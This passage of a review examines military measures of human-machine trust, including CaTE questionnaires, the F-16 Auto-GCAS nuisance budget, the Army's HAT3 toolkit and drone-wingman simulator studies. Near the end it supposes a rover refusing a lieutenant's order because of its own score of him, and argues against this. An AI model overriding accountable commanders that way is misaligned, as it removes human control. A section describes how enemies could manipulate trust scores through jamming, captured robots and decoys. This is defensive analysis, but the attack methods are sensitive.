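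TOAST's performance and understanding scores are more useful reported separately than combined. If two operators both rate a drone's performance highly but only one claims to understand the drone, the other is more likely to be unprepared when conditions change. Testers can't tell from TOAST alone whether trust is calibrated, because they must also compare the answers with the drone's results. A rover could produce rough equivalents of both scores for a human teammate. It could count the teammate's successes to measure performance, and count how often it correctly predicted the teammate's next action as a substitute for understanding.

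In 2023 the Pentagon set up the Center for Calibrated Trust Measurement and Evaluation (CaTE). According to Carnegie Mellon University's *SEI and DoD Center to Ensure Trustworthiness in AI Systems*, the centre works with every branch of the armed forces on human-machine teaming and measurable trust. Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues (2025) give the most detailed account of its fieldwork in *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems*. Their Army laboratory collected data from 114 soldiers at six kinds of event. Thirteen soldiers played out two attacks in a table-top wargame, first without robots and then with growing numbers of lethal drones and armed four-legged robots. Others used the weapons in a virtual environment, watched demonstrations or took part in exercises against a live opponent. At the live-fire events, 18 soldiers trained with a real drone and six with a real armed four-legged robot.

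The hardware failed at those last events. The drone trial stopped when all three drones had broken. The quadruped malfunctioned, and only four of the six soldiers managed to adjust its aim and complete a round of practice. Mezzacappa and colleagues call the broken drones an important data point on trust, but they publish no trust scores from any event, so readers cannot tell how far trust fell.

Researchers wrote a questionnaire for soldiers because general ones miss what matters to them in battle. It asked soldiers to choose between an AI and a "battle buddy" for jobs such as providing covering fire, guarding a flank and avoiding friendly fire. This is a step towards a shared metric because it holds the AI and the person to the same standard. But a preference is only relative, so a soldier who prefers the comrade may think the AI is nearly as good or may think it is useless.

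A more basic problem is that this version of the questionnaire may not be a clear measure of trust, as Mezzacappa and colleagues themselves conclude. When they analysed which answers went together, they found four groups. Three made sense: following the mission plan, danger or negligence, and comparison with a soldier. The fourth consisted of positive statements about trust that ran in the wrong direction. The researchers partly blame confusing questions and questions that asked two things at once. The centre's main new instrument was therefore still unfinished in 2025.

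*CaTE guidebook publication details and scope* (2026) describes CaTE's April 2025 guidebook, by Mellinger, Brooks, Fairfax and Justice, on developing and testing lethal autonomous weapons that use machine learning. The guidebook covers both the system's trustworthiness and the operator's trust in it.

The US Department of Defense (2025) lists further methods in its guidebook on testing autonomous systems, including task-based certification. Certification is the easiest part of this testing work for a robot to use. If testers certify a rover to read tags in clear air but not in smoke, its teammates' planning software can look that up before assigning a tag. But the certificate does not reflect how well the rover is working today. An equivalent for people would be a training record, which goes out of date in the same way.

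### Learning when to rely on an aircraft

The best-documented military case in service is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS) on the F-16 fighter. Pilots sometimes fly a working aircraft into the ground because they are disoriented or have blacked out under high acceleration. When a collision is imminent, Auto-GCAS takes control, pulls the aircraft up and hands control back. Pilots can switch the system off, so the Air Force cares whether they trust it.

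Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015), in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, surveyed and interviewed 15 test pilots about the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS). The pilots cared most that the system did not interrupt them needlessly. Its designers had similar priorities, ranking doing no harm first, not impeding the pilot second and avoiding collisions third. Simple arithmetic supports this order, even for a safety system. The designers expected that Auto-GCAS would have prevented up to 98 per cent of past accidents of this kind. If annoyed pilots switched it off on a tenth of flights, and accidents were spread evenly across flights, that figure would drop to about 88 per cent.

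To find out what counts as a nuisance, the developers had pilots fly towards terrain and pull up at the limit of their comfort. The pilots then rated their anxiety, which showed whether they had pulled up sooner or later than they intended. The developers used these flights to work out how early a recovery could begin without annoying the pilot. The "nuisance budget" is the time between that moment and the last moment when a recovery would still clear the ground. If the budget were 1.5 seconds, the system would have to begin every recovery within that window.

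Earlier systems used height above the ground instead of time. A limit of 300 metres gives a pilot three seconds when the aircraft is descending at 100 metres per second, but only one and a half at 200, so any fixed height would be too early for some dives or too late for others. Using time, Lyons and colleagues found that one equation roughly described what pilots would accept, whatever the aircraft.

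The nuisance budget is close to a trust measure that both pilots and aircraft can use. Pilots supplied it by flying, the aircraft applies it in fractions of a second, and it marks the point at which the aircraft stops relying on the pilot. But it is the same for every pilot, ace or novice, and the aircraft does not estimate whether a particular pilot is conscious.

The test pilots also trusted the system because they had seen it work, because its pull-up resembled the one they were trained to fly, and because two arrows on the display moved together as a recovery approached. Lyons and colleagues worry that a pilot could use the arrows to fly closer to the ground than before, believing that Auto-GCAS will always recover the aircraft. The display could therefore help a pilot who trusts the system too little but lead another to trust it too much.

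Test pilots are unusual because they had extensive experience with the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS) before it entered service. *AFOSR Study Evaluates Trust in Autonomous Systems* (Lachance, 2015) describes a four-year study that followed ordinary F-16 pilots after the Air Force introduced the system in September 2014. The researchers planned visits to bases including Aviano in Italy and Osan in South Korea. They also sent out a large survey in April 2015, two months after news reports credited the system with its first rescue, of an F-16 over Syria. *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* (Ho, Sadler and colleagues, 2017) reports the first year's results, which came from semi-structured interviews. Interviews can show instructors why pilots distrust a system and what to demonstrate to them, but the aircraft can't use them.

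### The US Army's trust toolkit

The Army Research Laboratory set out to measure trust during the mission. *Human-Autonomy Teaming Trust Toolkit (HAT3) Executive Summary* (Neubauer, Baker and colleagues, 2022) describes software that collects several kinds of data from a crew and displays them immediately or soon after. The laboratory designed it for a new generation of combat vehicles in which soldiers would work with autonomous systems. Its intended users range from researchers to commanding officers.

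The first version has two modules. One administers ten published trust questionnaires, four about a person's general readiness to trust and six about a particular system. The other analyses communication in three ways:

- how many messages each member sends, and on which radio network
- who talks to whom, as a network with statistics for each member
- which kinds of words people use, such as words for anger or positive emotion

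The network statistics include betweenness centrality, which is higher for members who lie on many of the shortest routes between other members. In the search team, if the searcher and both rovers can communicate only through the coordinator, the coordinator lies on the route between every pair of them. Neubauer and colleagues suggest starting any trust repair with the most central member, because information stops flowing if the others don't trust that member. The advice is sensible, but the statistic shows only where trust matters, so the coordinator would have the same score even if everyone in the team distrusted the coordinator's messages.

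A robot could compute the message counts and network statistics as easily as a person could read them off the screen, and the toolkit could treat a robot as another sender. These measures are hard to interpret, however, as the extra calls during the outage in the Bristol search experiment showed. Word analysis is harder still, because the speech-recognition software the laboratory tried made too many mistakes.

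The questionnaire display shows high trust in green and low trust in red, so a soldier who badly overtrusts a rover would appear in green, as if nothing were wrong. Neubauer and colleagues recognise this and expect to change the colours once the toolkit recommends when to intervene, so that red can mean either too much or too little trust. That change requires a figure for how trustworthy the machine is, which the first version does not calculate. Planned additions include heart, skin, eye and face measurements, a measure of stress in the voice, and data on the machine's performance.

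*Human-Autonomy Teaming Trust Toolkit (HAT3) Software Development Documentation and User Guide* (Neubauer, Fitzhugh and colleagues, 2023) names researchers as the toolkit's first users. Its executive summary illustrates the toolkit with invented data and records from a seven-person crew in a simulation, and describes no use in the field. According to the summary, the communication, body and face measures have not yet been fully validated as signs of trust.

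The ideas behind the toolkit have been used in settings closer to real operations than the software has. In *Evaluation of Human-Autonomy Team Trust for Weaponized Robotic Combat Vehicles*, Brewer, Baker and colleagues (2022) applied team trust metrics to crews who worked with armed uncrewed vehicles in live-fire gunnery and training exercises at Fort Carson, Colorado, in 2020. Army researchers have also used simulators, as in *Human–Autonomy Teaming* (Schaefer, Krausman and colleagues, 2020) and *Potential Indicators of Team Trust* (Crowell, Forster and colleagues, 2023). The U.S. Army's *Research suggests Soldiers, AI are trusting one another* describes a gunnery simulation with cadets. The experiment collected data to identify possible metrics, so the work was at a much earlier stage than the title's suggestion of mutual trust implies.

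### From dogfights to drone wingmen

DARPA's *ACE* describes Air Combat Evolution, a Pentagon research programme that used dogfighting to study trust in combat software. The programme's stated aim is to "measure, calibrate, increase, and predict" human trust. Calibrating trust can conflict with increasing it, since a pilot who already trusts the software too much needs to trust it less. DefenseScoop's *DOD issues open call to industry seeking new tools* notes that the programme's AI agents controlled a modified F-16 in test flights in December 2022.

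The pilot manages the wider mission while software flies the aircraft in combat. The programme used eye tracking and the pilot's use of the controls to measure trust. According to Halldale's *DARPA Selects SoarTech to Measure Human*, one contractor modelled pilots' trust and tested a display showing how trustworthy the AI was. The programme also partly funded *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft*, in which Smith and Schnell added a system that calibrates the pilot's attention. With it, task performance and trust rose and mental workload fell. But if a system steers where pilots look, their gaze can no longer serve as an independent measure of trust.

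The next step is for one pilot to direct several drones. PsyPost's *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms* reports an experiment in which fighter pilots dealt with one unreliable drone among reliable ones. The unreliable drone took more mental effort, but it did not lower the pilots' trust in the similar drones. The pilots showed component-level trust, unlike Keller and Rice's participants, who let one bad gauge aid affect how they treated a good one. Professional experience may explain the difference, but Joseph Lyons, one of the researchers, stresses that the drone experiment is a single study and needs repeating.

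*Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust* (Scielzo and Lin, 2025) measured trust in drone wingmen during missions in an F-16 simulator. Fourteen military pilots and 14 people with little or no flying experience each flew four missions of up to 15 minutes against air defences, with four drones that helped to tell real radar sites from decoys. A tablet showed the drones' combined confidence that each site was real. It also showed a trust scale from 1 to 5, which blinked if the participant had not used it for 45 seconds, so a mission could produce twenty ratings.

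Trust averaged 3.82 in missions where the drones' advice was mostly good and 2.37 where it was mostly bad. The ratings correlated moderately (0.59) with a version of Schaefer's questionnaire. So people can report trust during a demanding task, and their reports follow the machine's accuracy. However, the paper gives two conflicting schedules for the third and fourth missions. In the text, the third begins with three good recommendations and the fourth has none. In the design summary, the third has none and the fourth begins with two good ones. The text is probably right, because under the summary's schedule participants would have trusted drones that were always wrong more than drones that were sometimes right.

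Scielzo and Lin conclude that first impressions anchor trust. They compared a mission with three bad recommendations followed by two good ones with a mission that had three good recommendations followed by two bad ones. The missions therefore differed in the number of good recommendations as well as their order. A fairer comparison would use the same number of good recommendations in both missions.

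The in-flight ratings had no significant link to performance, although the paper's discussion reports one. Scores on Schaefer's questionnaire did correlate with the accuracy of participants' decisions (0.41), but this is weak evidence that trust improved accuracy, because good advice raises both. Heart rate also showed a statistically significant change around the moments when participants learned whether they had been right, but the change was about 0.07 standard deviations, far too small for a drone to infer one pilot's trust.

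The tablet could in principle respond to a falling rating, for example by showing more of each drone's raw data, but in this experiment it only recorded the ratings. Aptima's *‘TRUST’M’ models human-machine trust to establish, maintain, and repair trust* announces an Air Force-funded system that would go further by modelling a person's trust, assessing the machine's actual competence and adjusting the machine's behaviour so that the two match. This is the clearest military example of steering, but a company's announcement is not evidence that it works. The system also estimates only how far the person trusts the machine, not how far the machine should trust the person.

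### Outside the United States

Much of the writing on trust from other countries sets goals or makes arguments. NATO's 2021 principles for the responsible use of AI call for reliability and traceability, and an Australian defence report from the same year makes trust one of its five ethical headings. RUSI defines trust in AI without reference to intention or morality, and none of the three publications measures anyone's trust.

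*Make automation G.R.E.A.T again*, a French paper on fighter aviation, offers a useful standard for measurements. It favours studies with real operators, real tools and real consequences, and finds too few of them on French fighter pilots. The American evidence looks thinner by that standard. The wingman experiment had real pilots in half its seats, but the drones were simulated and there was no danger. In CaTE's live-fire events, soldiers used real weapons but fired at practice targets. Only the Auto-GCAS fieldwork clearly meets all three conditions.

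British researchers have come closest to a trust metric that both humans and robots can use. The Satisficing Trust project, which produced Hunt and colleagues' definitions and the Bristol search, was intended partly for defence and security. Its examples include bomb disposal, but its evidence so far is civilian.

Bomb disposal would be a demanding test of trust in both directions. The operator relies on the robot's camera and arm, and the robot relies on the operator not to send a command that sets off the device. A robot could ask for confirmation more often from an operator whose recent commands had been erratic. But a mistake could do so much harm that a fixed rule requiring confirmation of every dangerous command, whoever gives it, would probably be better than any trust score.

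Patrols provide little evidence for a trust score because almost nothing happens. If a guard robot completes 200 quiet rounds and each counts as a success, a Beta score that started at 0.5 would pass 0.99, but nobody would know whether the robot could spot an intruder. Auto-GCAS had a similar problem because most pilots never need it, so its developers demonstrated recoveries. A security team could likewise stage intrusions and score both the robot and the human guards only on those.

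### Who holds the score

| Measure | Who trusts whom | What it records | Could a robot use it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| TOAST | Operator trusts system | Ratings of understanding and performance | Only as a report about its operator |
| CaTE questionnaire | Soldier trusts armed robot or drone | Ratings, and choices between AI and a comrade | Not reliably, until the questions improve |
| Auto-GCAS nuisance budget | Pilot trusts aircraft | How late pilots choose to pull up | Yes, the aircraft already applies it |
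| HAT3 | Crew members trust one another and machines | Questionnaires and messages | It could compute the message statistics, but their meaning is uncertain |
| Gaze in air combat | Pilot trusts dogfighting software | Where the pilot looks | Perhaps, to adjust a display |
| In-flight rating | Pilot trusts drones' advice | A number from 1 to 5 | Yes, though the experiment did not try it |

In every row except HAT3's, the only trustor is a person. Neither these programmes nor the British work reports a measure in service that covers both people's trust in robots and robots' trust in people. A machine uses the nuisance budget in service, but the budget represents what pilots in general will tolerate.

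### When an enemy can change the score

An enemy can choose which failures a team sees, and this undermines trust scores that work well in settings such as fires, where smoke and rubble cause failures at random.

Jamming is the simplest way for an enemy to lower a robot's trust score. Suppose a rover may drive itself while its score is at least 0.70, and it has answered 18 of 20 calls, for a score of 0.90. An enemy then jams its next six calls. If the team counts these as failures, the score drops to 18 out of 26, or 0.69, and a human operator has to drive the rover over the link that the enemy is jamming. The handover rule, which makes sense for ordinary faults, would then help the enemy stop the rover.

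Teams that detect interference can choose not to count a rover's silence as failure. But an enemy controlling a rover could then silence it at will and make jamming look like the cause. The best protection is probably to leave the rover's trust score unchanged, widen the uncertainty around it, and require a second source before anyone acts on its next report. Jamming would also cause trouble for the Army's toolkit, which needs a wireless network.

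A second source helps less if the enemy has deceived the sensors. Suppose a site is equally likely to be a real radar or a decoy, and each of two drones identifies such sites correctly 90 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent and both report a radar, the chance that it is real is about 99 per cent. If a good decoy fools both drones' cameras in the same way, the chance stays at 90 per cent despite the second report. The drones' confidence may not drop either, since a good decoy looks normal to them. Combining different kinds of sensor, or a drone and a person, would be safer than adding more identical drones.

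In Scielzo and Lin's simulator, participants' trust could follow the drones' accuracy because the experimenter reported after each decision whether it was right. In a war, such reports may arrive late, or the enemy may fake them, so a pilot could go on trusting drones that had repeatedly been wrong.

An enemy can also exploit a trust score by building it up before deceiving the team. If a captured rover starts at 0.5 and gives 40 correct reports on trivial matters, its score rises to 0.98. One false report that leads a squad into an ambush lowers it only to 0.95. Weighting failures by the harm they cause would lower the score further, but only after the ambush. A team should therefore limit how much any one member's score can justify when a decision is irreversible. An enemy might also stage false alarms until soldiers distrust a good sensor and switch it off, which may be cheaper than destroying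 it.

Trust scores are worth stealing because an enemy could use them to choose targets. A display of the most central member of a communication network shows a commander where trust matters most, but it would also show an enemy whom to jam or attack first.

Testers can check in advance whether an opponent could manipulate a trust metric. The Department of Defense includes adversarial testing in its guidebook, along with runtime assurance, in which a separate monitor checks a system while it operates and can switch it to a safe fallback. For trust metrics, adversarial testing would mean letting a skilled opponent try to raise or lower a score and recording what the team then did. Published trials of trust measures have so far mostly tested whether scores follow genuine successes and failures.

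### Rank and legal responsibility

A soldier may send a robot ahead because a sergeant said so. A toolkit that counts this as delegation is measuring obedience, which Mayer and colleagues distinguished from trust. Rank can also affect questionnaire answers. Neubauer and colleagues want commanders to see each soldier's trust at a glance, and a soldier who knows that low trust will appear to the commander as a red square has a reason to give a higher number. Researchers can promise to keep answers private, but a commander who uses the answers to run a mission cannot make that promise.

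Higher ranks also have different information. The National Academies committee points out that a unit's local goals can conflict with broader strategy, and that people may distrust an AI because it acts on more information than they have. Suppose headquarters orders a rover to leave a squad in the middle of a search and guard a bridge. Under Hunt and colleagues' definition, the squad would probably rate the rover's integrity as poor, while headquarters would rate it as excellent. The rover's record should therefore include whose goals each rating was based on and whether the rover was following an order.

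Trust metrics are harder to use when robots score the people who command them. A rover might estimate that a lieutenant's route choices succeed 55 per cent of the time. Reporting the risk it sees on the next route would be useful. But if the rover refused an order to take that route because of the lieutenant's score, it would take the decision away from the person accountable for it. If an order is unlawful, the rover's objection should rest on the rule the order breaks, regardless of the officer's score.

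Deveraux (2026), in a monograph from the US Army War College, argues that policy on lethal autonomous weapons should define appropriate human judgement throughout the engagement, including when, where and how commanders use the weapon, rather than fixate on what an operator can do after activating it. This approach suits situations where jamming is a risk, since a commander may be unable to intervene later. The commander also can't act on a live trust score that falls after the link fails, and so has to decide beforehand what the machine must do in that case, such as stop or return.

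A stored score could help an inquiry establish what a commander knew. If the log shows that a rover's integrity score was 0.70 when the task required 0.85, the commander will have to explain the decision to send it. This could make commanders more careful, but it could also lead them to follow the score against their own judgement to avoid blame, or to set requirements so low that every score meets them. An inquiry would therefore need the evidence behind the score and the name of whoever set the requirement, as well as the two numbers.
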